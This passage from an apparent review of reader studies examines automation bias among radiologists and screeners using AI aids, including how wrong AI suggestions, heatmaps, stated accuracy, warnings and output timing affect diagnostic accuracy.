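The distance between the two criteria, which Meyer and Kuchar use as their measure, also needs a baseline. In the example, the distance is already about 0.5 for the first verdicts, because the radiologist and the AI tend to find the same cases suspicious, and it rises to about 1.7 for the final verdicts. Both figures are rough because only five of the non-flagged cases are diseased.

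### Compliance in the cabin-baggage study

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, applied the compliance and non-flag formulas to 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students. They excluded one student for very poor performance. Participants searched 265 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or knife. A random half of each group had an automatic aid that they could switch off, set to mark the whole bag or set to frame the suspicious item. The aid flagged every bag that contained a weapon, but it sometimes flagged harmless bags or framed the wrong object.

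| | Screeners without the aid | Screeners with the aid | Students without the aid | Students with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| c | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Compliance | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Reliance on a non-flag | – | 96% | – | 88% |

The aid improved detection only among the students. It also lowered c in both groups, so people called more bags suspicious when they used it. The paper's discussion describes this shift in the opposite direction. The screeners followed both kinds of output more often than the students did, although the two groups reported about equal trust in the aid. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that the screeners' compliance of 76% almost matches the aid's reliability of 75%, and suggest that experts are better at judging how reliable it is.

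Skill alone could explain most of the difference between screeners and students. The d' and c values imply that, without the aid, screeners would stop about 76% of the bags with weapons and 6% of the harmless ones, while students would stop about 48% and 11%. If at least three-quarters of the aid's flags fell on bags with weapons, screeners who never saw a flag would still have a "compliance" of about 60%, and students about 40%, a gap as large as the observed one. Students without the aid would also clear about 89% of harmless bags, so their 88% reliance on non-flags is no evidence that the absence of a flag influenced them. These are estimates from group averages, but they show that compliance and reliance rates need an unaided baseline even when they are measured separately.

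### Graded scores

Yes-or-no verdicts miss smaller changes of mind. If readers give a score for how suspicious a case looks, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final score − first score) ÷ (AI score − first score)

Weight of advice is the change in a reader's score after seeing the AI's output, divided by the gap between her first score and the AI's. A value of 0 means that she ignored the AI, and 1 means that she adopted its score. Suppose the radiologist in the example also scores each case from 0 to 100. On the ten flagged cases she had cleared, her average score rises from 30 to 45 and the AI's average is 80, so her weight of advice is 15 ÷ 50, or 0.3. On the 11 unflagged cases she had found suspicious, her average falls from 60 to 40 and the AI's average is 20, so her weight of advice is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. She therefore gives non-flags more weight than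 flags. The measure becomes unstable when the reader's first score is close to the AI's, because the divisor is then near zero.

It also can't show how much weight the AI deserved. Agarwal and colleagues address this by comparing each radiologist's estimate with what Bayes' rule would give:

log-odds of final estimate = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log-odds of her own estimate

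Here d is a weight, unrelated to d'. A perfect Bayesian has b = d = 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight compared with her own judgement, which the investigators call automation neglect. If b is larger than d, she gives it too much, which they call automation bias, using the term more broadly than its strict definition. For example, a radiologist who puts the chance of disease at 20% and sees a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 6 should raise her estimate to 60%. With b = 0.5 and d = 1, she would raise it only to 38%.

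In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI too little weight (automation neglect).

These mistakes help explain why the radiologists' average accuracy didn't improve, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them and its predictions brought their estimates 18.3% closer to its own. The AI improved accuracy when it was confident that disease was absent, or when the radiologists were unsure. It reduced accuracy when its own prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologists had been confident that disease was absent, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the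 combined opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, but the results held under several other ways of setting the standard.

### Reading time and gaze

Reading time can show whether clinicians check the AI's output, but an average across all cases may hide changes in how they divide their time. Suppose the radiologist in the example spends 60 seconds on every case without the AI. With it, she spends 90 seconds on each of the 23 flagged cases and 50 on each of the 77 others. Her average is still about 59 seconds, but she now spends less time on the unflagged cases, which include any disease the AI missed. Researchers should therefore report times for flagged and unflagged cases separately.

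Practice can also be mistaken for an effect of AI. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then 50 different ones with it. Their reading time fell from 3,279 to 1,926 seconds and their scores rose, but these changes could also have come from practice or from a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists became faster as they got used to the software, whereas the AI itself slowed them by about 4%.

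Eye-tracking cameras measure how long a reader looks at a marked area, how much of the rest of the image she searches and whether she ever looks at the tumour. Researchers can then tell whether she missed a tumour because she never looked at it or because she looked at it and misjudged it, which they can't tell from her verdict alone.

As a cruder substitute, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used hospital software to record how often radiologists moved the mouse pointer over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags, while those who rarely did it and those who did it most both agreed with 81%. Two radiologists can therefore reject the same share of flags even though one examines them closely and the other barely looks at them.

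### Test conditions and real work

Reader studies often use AI systems and case mixes that no hospital would have. In the baggage-screening study, the aid never missed a weapon, so the study couldn't test whether people would notice a weapon the aid had failed to flag. Half the cases in both that study and Bernstein's were positive, which may change how readily readers accept a flag.

Readers also know that a mistake in a test can't hurt a patient, though this may not reduce their effort much. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy and found that it made no significant difference. Their participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays at the hospital. But a bonus doesn't recreate the fear of a lawsuit. Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists followed false flags slightly more often when told that the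 AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and real legal risk could have a larger effect.

### Differences between readers

AI may help some readers and harm others even when its average effect is near zero. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such differences among 140 radiologists, using data from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimated probability of disease and a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the AI, individual radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect ranged from a 1.3-point increase in error to a 1.4-point reduction.

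Part of that spread is chance, since each radiologist read only 60 patients' X-rays. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by pulling extreme results towards the average. After this correction, the half who benefited most still gained about 0.5 points, while the other half lost about 0.4. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

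Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from the AI either. A radiologist who does badly by chance in a session without the AI will probably do better next time, whatever help she gets. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make weaker radiologists seem to benefit more than they do. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both original error and improvement, each extra point of original error seemed to add about 0.3 points of benefit. When they used separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

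Practice records from the embolism study also show wide differences, with some radiologists rejecting half of the AI's flags and others accepting nearly all of them. Women rejected 12% on average and men 18%, but experience made no clear difference. The most extreme rates should be read with caution, because the typical radiologist in the quarter with the fewest scans read only seven. About one scan in ten was flagged, so such a radiologist might see only one flag in the whole study, making their rejection rate either 0% or 100%.

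## What do readers do when the AI is wrong?

Automation bias can appear only when the AI is wrong, so investigators have deliberately shown readers incorrect outputs. Some invented the errors or altered a real program's output, while others collected cases that a program had actually got wrong. An error may be a false flag, which marks a healthy case as suspicious, or a false non-flag, which leaves a diseased case unmarked.

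### How far accuracy falls

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. Categories 1 and 2 mean nothing looks suspicious, 3 means a finding is probably harmless, and 4 and 5 mean increasing suspicion of cancer. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the program, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

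| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who had over 15 years of experience on average, got more than half of the 12 mammograms wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

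These drops of 37 to 60 percentage points overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they also include the help the radiologists got from correct ones. The radiologists saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misclassified on their own. A wrong category also doesn't always change a woman's care, since categories 1 and 2 both mean that she needs no further tests.

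Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found a similar gap in an online experiment. They asked 92 radiologists to classify each breast on 15 mammograms, and made eight of the 30 AI suggestions wrong. The radiologists were right about 78% of the breasts with a correct suggestion and 28% of those with a wrong one. Overall they were right 64% of the time and the AI 73%, so they would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. The radiologists therefore accepted many wrong suggestions but also rejected many correct ones, which Brady and colleagues call algorithmic aversion.

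In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 doctors training in radiology read 15 fictional breast-imaging reports without images, which ChatGPT had written and two radiologists had checked. Each report had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so that case difficulty could not explain a difference in the trainees' decisions. Each trainee saw only one version of a case. They recommended the right management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 84.0% of evaluations with a correct estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one.

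Trainees who saw a wrong estimate still put the case in the right BI-RADS group in 93 of 150 evaluations. In 18 of those 93 (19.4%), however, they chose the wrong management that the AI's estimate implied. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues interpret this as trainees keeping their own view of the findings but deferring to the AI on management. They add that the reverse, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. The paper's totals contradict that figure. Trainees chose the right management in 101 evaluations, so at least 26 of the 150 (17%) must have combined it with a wrong category. The evidence that management is easier to sway than categorisation is therefore weak.

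In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a sequential study of X-ray images, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. With effects of that size, the feedback would lower average accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than about three-quarters of cases.

### False flags and false non-flags

In Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The AI's results included eight false flags and four unflagged cancers, and the experiment compared three ways of showing the AI's results. In all three, the word "Abnormal" or "Normal" appeared in the corner of the image and the experimenter read it aloud. In one session the radiologists believed that nobody would save the result, and in another that it would stay in the patient's file. In the last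 session they again believed that it would stay on file, and a box outlined the suspicious area on every flagged image.

| | Misses on the four unflagged cancers | False alarms on the eight falsely flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept on file, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

False flags and false non-flags raised radiologists' error rates by a similar number of percentage points. But radiologists without the AI were already wrong on about half of the falsely flagged patients, so false flags had fewer correct decisions to overturn. Of the readings that would have been correct without the AI, false flags turned between 60% and 71% into errors, and false non-flags between 18% and 31%. These shares are rough because the estimates for falsely flagged patients have wide margins.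 The rise in false alarms with boxes also narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), although it is described as significant in the paper's abstract.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found nearly the opposite. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a program from Lunit. The investigators deliberately included many of the program's real errors: 14 cancers it failed to mark and 14 healthy women it marked. The typical reader found 71% of the unmarked cancers without the AI but only 39% with it. However, readers cleared more of the falsely marked women with the AI (39%) than without it (21%).

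The marks may have helped readers dismiss false alarms because each came with a score from 0 to 100, and the program showed everything that scored 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* includes a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this mammogram without the AI, but only two did with the AI. All three scores are below the thresholds of 40 and 53.4 that the Stockholm investigators used with Lunit's software, so a reader could reasonably have taken them to mean that nothing was seriously wrong.

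Alternatively, readers may have demanded more evidence for every recall in the second round. They would then have missed more unmarked cancers and raised fewer false alarms, whatever they thought of individual marks. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found the same combination of lower sensitivity and higher specificity when readers used genuine AI output.

Eye tracking gave some evidence that readers searched less carefully when the AI missed a cancer. Their gaze paused 0.44 times per second on these mammograms, compared with 0.47 without the AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's conclusion that reduced search effort left cancers undetected. But the pause rate fell by only about 6%, while the share of cancers found fell by almost half. Readers may have looked at many of the missed tumours and dismissed them, but an average for the whole mammogram can't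 show whether they did.

Taib and colleagues saw no change in gaze on correctly marked mammograms, but RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports another eye-tracking study in which the AI led radiologists to focus more on suspicious areas and detect cancer more accurately.

In the two experiments that used written or on-screen suggestions, false reassurance seemed to do more harm. The table gives all four sets of results as errors.

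| | After false alarm from the AI | After false reassurance from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | False alarms rose from 51% to 81–86% | Misses rose from 3% to 21–33% |
| Taib and colleagues | False alarms fell from 79% to 61% | Misses rose from 29% to 61% |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 58% of radiologists' ratings were also too high | 73% of radiologists' ratings were also too low |
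| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage trainees | Wrong management of benign cases: 24% with a correct estimate, 52% with a wrong one | Wrong management of malignant cases: 8% with a correct estimate, 52% with a wrong one |

The studies disagree partly because they used different cases. A reader who is unsure has good reason to rely more on the AI. In Bernstein's study, the false flags were on healthy patients whose X-rays already confused the radiologists, while the unflagged cancers were ones the radiologists almost never missed on their own. The unmarked cancers in Taib's study were harder, and readers missed 29% of them without help. Pathologists seem to behave similarly. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which an AI assistant improved their overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

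Readers may also follow a flag because of what could happen if they ignore it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) studied nine radiologists and radiology trainees who looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Two of them said they would feel compelled to order follow-up for a flagged patient because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Showing such readers that the AI is often wrong might not stop them from following false flags, because they would be doing so without trusting it.

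The harm each kind of error does in screening depends partly on how common it is and how often readers follow it. In the earlier example of 10,000 women at 0.7% prevalence, the AI flags 397 healthy women and leaves 22 cancers unflagged, or 18 false flags for every false non-flag. If readers followed both equally often, the false non-flags would do more total harm only if one missed cancer was worse than 18 needless recalls. At the illustrative ratio of 50 needless recalls to one missed cancer, they would do almost three times as much harm. In double reading, a consensus discussion can still dismiss a false flag, but a woman whom both readers clear never reaches that discussion.

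### Do heatmaps help?

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the AI's output. In principle, a radiologist who can see what the AI responded to should find it easier to reject a mistake.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports a study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, that tested this idea. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations in three sessions: without AI, with AI suggestions, and with suggestions plus heatmaps. The investigators moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one category. The radiologists saw half of these altered suggestions before deciding and the other half after recording a decision, which they could then revise.

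| | AI shown first | AI shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong suggestion, no heatmap | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| Followed the wrong suggestion, with heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

In the raw counts, radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions about half as often with heatmaps, but other features of the study design may have contributed. The heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had more practice with the AI. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following a wrong suggestion with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them. For the cases where the AI came first, that corresponds to a fall from 36% to about 24%, a smaller drop than in the raw counts.

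The way the investigators created the errors may also have made the heatmaps look more useful than they would be in practice. The report mentions changes to the categories but not to the heatmaps. If only the categories were changed, each heatmap still came from the program's original analysis and could contradict the false suggestion, for example by highlighting a tumour that had been recategorised as harmless. When a program makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis.

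The larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no benefit. The number of errors did not differ significantly between radiologists who saw only a suggestion and those who could also open a heatmap, or a heatmap and a chart of the features behind the suggestion. Radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they were available, so lack of interest in them can't explain the result. They looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. These heatmaps were also artificial, drawn by a senior radiologist around the areas most likely to look diseased. The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit because it divided 92 radiologists among seven groups, including four that tested whether videos praising or criticising medical AI changed their decisions.

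Dratsch's radiologists also had a heatmap that they could turn on and off, and their accuracy still collapsed when the suggestion was wrong.

Radiologists in Bernstein's experiment missed fewer unflagged cancers when flagged images had boxes around suspicious areas (20.7%, down from 33.0%). That is a difference of two or three readings out of 20, and practice could explain it because the session with boxes came last. The unflagged images had no boxes, so any benefit must have been indirect. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on flagged images and left them more attention for the others.

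Visual explanations may be more useful to doctors who don't specialise in reading images. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a German-led study in which annotated advice made internal medicine and emergency doctors significantly more accurate on chest X-rays, while radiologists improved only slightly. Higher overall accuracy does not show that these doctors could recognise a wrong annotation.

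Pesapane has since become more cautious about heatmaps. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he writes that a heatmap "indicates where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises radiologists to treat heatmaps as a prompt to look again, and to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. His experiment gives the second piece of advice little support, because radiologists followed wrong suggestions almost as often when they had already recorded a decision as when they saw the AI first. The comparison is imperfect, since radiologists whose first decision was correct had to change their minds to follow the AI, whereas some of the errors in the AI-first cases might have happened without it.

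### Does experience protect?

More experienced readers followed fewer wrong outputs in most of these experiments, but the size of the difference varied widely. The difference was clearest in the aneurysm study, where Kim and colleagues used 20 brain scans, ten of which had at least one false flag from a commercial program. Each reader saw every scan with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. Different readers saw different scans with the AI first, so practice is a less likely explanation here than in the Milan or Bernstein studies.

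| | Rated the falsely flagged artery "certainly" free of an aneurysm, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three inexperienced readers | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Three moderately experienced readers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Three very experienced readers | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false findings with the AI, up from nine without it. But their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, adding 11 correct detections across the three readers. A hospital that removed the AI to prevent the 12 extra MRI recommendations would also have lost those detections. The more experienced readers gained little from the AI because they already found nearly every aneurysm alone. None of the cases tested how readers would respond to an aneurysm that the AI missed, and many readers assumed that its makers had designed it to miss very few.

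In the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, trainees in their first three years chose the right management 77.3% of the time when given a correct estimate and 45.3% when given a wrong one. Trainees in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a period of specialist training in breast imaging, were almost unaffected, at 90.7% and 89.3%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, students' accuracy fell 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, twice the average drop for all participants.

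The differences among practising breast radiologists were smaller. In Milan, the two least experienced radiologists followed 25 of 60 wrong suggestions that they saw before deciding, and the two most experienced followed 18. With only two people in each group, individual habits could explain the gap. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, but more than half of their participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so the experiment included few specialists.

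Some of this protection probably comes from better reading rather than greater suspicion of the AI. An ideal user gives the AI less weight when her own evidence is better, so a skilled radiologist would follow fewer of its errors than a beginner, even if both had the same opinion of the AI. Years of practice are only a rough measure of this skill, which may be why they did not predict who benefited from AI in the data Yu and colleagues analysed.

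Experience also seems to protect readers better against false flags than against the program's failures to flag disease. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than more experienced ones to follow suggestions that were too high. Taib's readers, who had a median of 14 years of experience, handled false marks well, yet they lost 32 points of sensitivity on the cancers the program missed. Hall reports that the radiologist Paola Clauser pointed out this contrast in an editorial.

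A plausible reason for the difference is that experienced readers can look at a false flag and recognise the finding as harmless, such as a normal loop in an artery. When the AI fails to flag a tumour, they have nothing to check, and their knowledge of tumours doesn't help if they haven't noticed it. The trainees' results fit this explanation. Despite false reassurance about cancer, 96% of the advanced trainees chose the right management, but they were reading reports that already described the suspicious finding.

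### Errors far more frequent than in practice

The main objection to these experiments is that the AI was wrong much more often than a program in clinical use would be. The share of wrong outputs was 13% in Bernstein's experiment, 27% in Rezazade Mehrizi's, 30% in Dratsch's main set and in the Milan study, 47% in Taib's and 50% in Dusunceli Atman's. In the screening example with 0.7% prevalence, the AI gives a wrong output for about 4% of women. The gap is even larger for cancers the AI missed, which made up 23% of Taib's mammograms but would make up about 0.2% in the screening example.

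The experiments can't show how many patients AI errors would harm in practice, because the fall in average accuracy depends directly on how many errors the investigators put in. Pesapane and his colleagues acknowledge this and say their results show that wrong advice can sway radiologists, not how often it does so in screening. Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), likewise treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses to test.

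A high error rate could raise or lower the share of errors that readers follow. Readers who notice several mistakes may become suspicious, so they might follow a rare error in practice more readily than they followed the frequent ones in a test. The trainees did notice mistakes, rating their confidence in wrong estimates at a median of 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for correct ones. Some investigators, however, took steps to build trust. Dratsch began with ten correct suggestions, Kim showed readers five correct examples, and Bernstein told radiologists that each program had an AUC above 0.85. In practice, readers could also check prior images and ask colleagues, which might help them catch mistakes.

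The basic causal finding still holds despite this objection. Bernstein's radiologists judged the same X-rays with and without a wrong output, and in Milan some radiologists abandoned correct decisions they had already recorded. Bernstein and colleagues report a similar result from an older experiment with different readers in each group. When an early computer-aided detection program failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers who used it recognised the cancer, compared with 46% of those who read without it.

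These readers may have followed wrong AI results without relying on the AI too much. In Bernstein's test, 41 of 49 flags and 37 of 41 non-flags were correct, so a radiologist usually had good reason to take them seriously, and even an ideal reader would have followed some of the wrong ones. To identify excessive reliance, investigators need to vary the AI's accuracy and measure whether readers adjust their reliance.

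## Does reliance follow the AI's accuracy, and does stating the accuracy help?

People who calibrate their reliance should follow an accurate AI more than an inaccurate one. Kunar and colleagues tested this with the search task described earlier, using red boxes at three levels of accuracy. The most accurate boxes marked 10 of 12 cancers. At each level, one group of participants learned the accuracy in advance and another did not. A seventh group had no boxes.

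### Varying the accuracy and disclosing it

The investigators recruited 645 volunteers online and did not require medical training. Each volunteer took part in one condition. Each condition with boxes had about 100 people, and the one without had 44. After a training session, the volunteers judged the 200 mammograms, including 12 (6%) in which the investigators had pasted a cancer into a healthy image.

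The boxes marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group. Three of the six groups read their figure beforehand, for example that the box "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time". The other three knew only that boxes could be wrong or missing. In all six groups, 47 of the 188 healthy mammograms also had a box.

| Cancers correctly boxed | Cancers with a box in the wrong place | Cancers with no box | Share of all boxes that marked a cancer | Share of unboxed mammograms with a cancer |
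|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 (33%) | 4 | 4 | 4 of 55 (7%) | 4 of 145 (2.8%) |
| 8 of 12 (67%) | 2 | 2 | 8 of 57 (14%) | 2 of 143 (1.4%) |
| 10 of 12 (83%) | 1 | 1 | 10 of 58 (17%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

Participants missed fewer cancers as the accuracy rose, whether or not they knew what it was, but this doesn't show that they relied more on the better boxes. Suppose a participant misses 10% of correctly boxed cancers and 40% of the rest, whatever the accuracy. She would miss 30% of all cancers at the lowest accuracy and 15% at the highest, because more of the cancers would be correctly boxed.

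False alarms are a better test, because healthy mammograms had the same 47 boxes at all three accuracy levels. If participants had trusted the more accurate boxes more, they should have accepted more of these false ones, but the false-alarm rate did not differ significantly between the levels. The experiment therefore gives little sign that reliance followed accuracy. An ideal participant wouldn't have changed their reliance much either, since five out of six boxes were wrong even at the highest accuracy.

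Disclosing the AI's accuracy made participants' performance worse. It raised their false-alarm and recall rates and lowered d' and the PPV of their "cancer" verdicts, without reducing misses. False alarms increased when the AI's accuracy was 33% or 67%, but not when it was 83%. The effects were small, with disclosure accounting for less than 2% of the variation in false alarms, and the evidence at 33% was weak (p = 0.02).

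Participants who knew that the accuracy was 33% or 67% raised about as many false alarms as participants who had no boxes. Those who had the 33% boxes but didn't know the accuracy raised significantly fewer. Disclosure may therefore have cancelled a benefit of the boxes, leaving people no worse off than without them.

### How participants may have understood the percentage

The figure participants read was a sensitivity. Some may have mistaken it for the PPV, and so trusted a box almost five times as much as the PPV warranted. Kunar and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, although they suggest that disclosure may have led to overtrust.

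The false alarms don't fit this idea well. This confusion should have increased false alarms most at 83%, where participants would take nearly every box for a cancer, but disclosure had no effect on false alarms there. Disclosing 83% may have made no difference because participants already assumed that boxes were usually right. But then disclosing 33% should have made them more sceptical and reduced their false alarms, and it increased them.

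The percentage may also have changed how participants treated mammograms without a box. An AI that marks only a third of cancers gives little reassurance when it marks nothing. Participants who knew this had reason to look harder at unboxed mammograms and call more of them suspicious, which would add false alarms on the 141 healthy ones. At 83% they had much less reason to do so. Kunar and colleagues similarly suggest that people who learned of a low accuracy stopped using the boxes.

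Counting the false alarms separately for healthy mammograms with and without a box would help to show which explanation is right. The extra false alarms should fall mainly on those with a box if participants mistook the sensitivity for a PPV, and on those without one if participants lost confidence in the absence of a box. Kunar and colleagues analysed all the healthy mammograms together, but their data are public, so other researchers could check. A new experiment could also tell one group the sensitivity and another the PPV, for instance by saying that about one box in six marks a cancer.

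### Warnings

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, used words instead of percentages in three experiments, each with 40 volunteers. Half the volunteers read instructions that praised the boxes, and the other half read a warning.

The mild warning said the boxes could make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The strong warning said the boxes were often wrong and told people to ignore them. The comparison group read that the boxes were accurate and should be used.

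| | Mild warning, a mass in 50% of images | Strong warning, cancer in 50% | Strong warning, cancer in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses when the box was in the wrong place | No significant difference | Fewer | No significant difference |
| False alarms on healthy mammograms with a box | No significant difference | Fewer | Fewer |
| Misses when the box was right | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

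The strong warning reduced some of the errors that wrong boxes cause, and volunteers still found as many of the correctly boxed cancers. When cancer was rarer, it reduced only false alarms. Kunar and Watson attribute this to people searching less and demanding more evidence when targets are rare, which the warning did nothing to counter. They expect that a warning may not reduce misses in screening, where cancer is much rarer still.

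The experiments had no group with neutral instructions, so part of the difference could come from the praise. With about 20 people in each group, the evidence was weak at 50% prevalence (p = 0.04 for misses and 0.03 for false alarms) but stronger at 10% (p = 0.005). Volunteers told to ignore the boxes still made more mistakes when a box was wrong. Kunar and Watson think a bright red box draws the eye whether or not people want to use it.

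The strong warning may have worked better than the percentage because it concerned the boxes themselves. "Finds 33% of cancers" indicates how many cancers the AI misses, but not how many of its boxes are false. "Often incorrect" is closer to a description of the PPV, the share of boxes that mark a cancer. The warning fit the low-prevalence experiment better, because only 20% of boxes marked a cancer when a tenth of the mammograms had one, compared with 57% when half did. A warning that is accurate in an enriched reader study would therefore be too mild for screening, where cancer is rarer.

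### The wording of the output

The AI's messages also affect how readers respond. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the boxes with a message beside the mammogram. Across four experiments, a total of 152 students each judged 300 mammograms, 10% of them with cancer. The simulated AI flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy mammograms.

A flag read either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". In two experiments, unflagged mammograms had no message. In the other two, they had the matching negative message, "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

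Students missed more cancers when every mammogram carried a message than when only the flagged ones did. The gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was also wider. The message "Cancer Absent" therefore probably reassured students more than a blank space did, although the two were used for the same mammograms and so gave the same information.

Overall misses were lowest when flagged mammograms read "Cancer Present" and the others had no message. False alarms, recall rate and PPV did not differ significantly between the four versions. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing the "Cancer Present" version in clinics. The evidence for the blunter wording is weak, however, because students in the experiment that used "Cancer Likely" on flagged mammograms only missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. Both wordings were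 also inaccurate, because only 18% of the flagged mammograms contained a cancer.

### Showing the output later

In two experiments with 20 students each, reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) varied when the boxes appeared. Every student judged 1,000 mammograms with boxes visible from the start and another 1,000 with boxes available only after a first verdict. One in ten mammograms had a cancer.

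In the first experiment, students could choose whether to see the boxes after giving their verdict. They asked for the boxes on only 34% of mammograms, and not significantly more often when a cancer was present. Compared with showing the boxes from the start, offering this choice raised misses from 26% to 32% but cut false alarms from 30% to 17%. Radiologists may be more willing to look. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' overall accuracy figures imply that their radiologists consulted the AI's suggestion for most decisions. They were right 65% of the time when they consulted it and 61% when they didn't, though they may have consulted it for different kinds of case.

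In the second experiment, students always gave a first verdict before the boxes appeared, then confirmed or changed it. Misses fell from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in false alarms. The improvement came from cancers with a box in the wrong place. When the box was in the right place, students missed 11% of cancers if they saw it late and 6% if they saw it from the start, perhaps because some of them defended their first answer. If the AI rarely misplaced its boxes, showing them late would therefore prevent fewer misses and cause more.

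Some of the improvement may not reflect cancers that students found. They pressed a key for "present" without pointing to the tumour, so a student who accepted a box in the wrong place got credit for detecting the cancer elsewhere in the image. Kunar acknowledges this limitation. The second verdict took only half a second on average, so students are unlikely to have searched the image again.

Showing the computer's marks only after radiologists have read the image could also make their first reading less careful. In an eye-tracking study that Kunar cites, people searched less of the image on their first look when they knew the marks would follow, and radiologists might do the same. They may not gain much from late presentation anyway, since recording a decision first barely protected radiologists in the Milan experiment that AuntMinnieEurope describes.

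### How far volunteers can stand in for radiologists

Kunar's group defends the use of volunteers by arguing that experts and novices share the same basic processes of visual search. Volunteers are also available in the numbers needed to test rare cancers, and investigators know exactly which cancers the volunteers miss. The group's main finding was that wrong prompts mislead people, and Bernstein and colleagues, among others, found the same in radiologists. Kunar and Watson also cite a study in which eight radiologists detected fewer abnormalities outside the marked areas.

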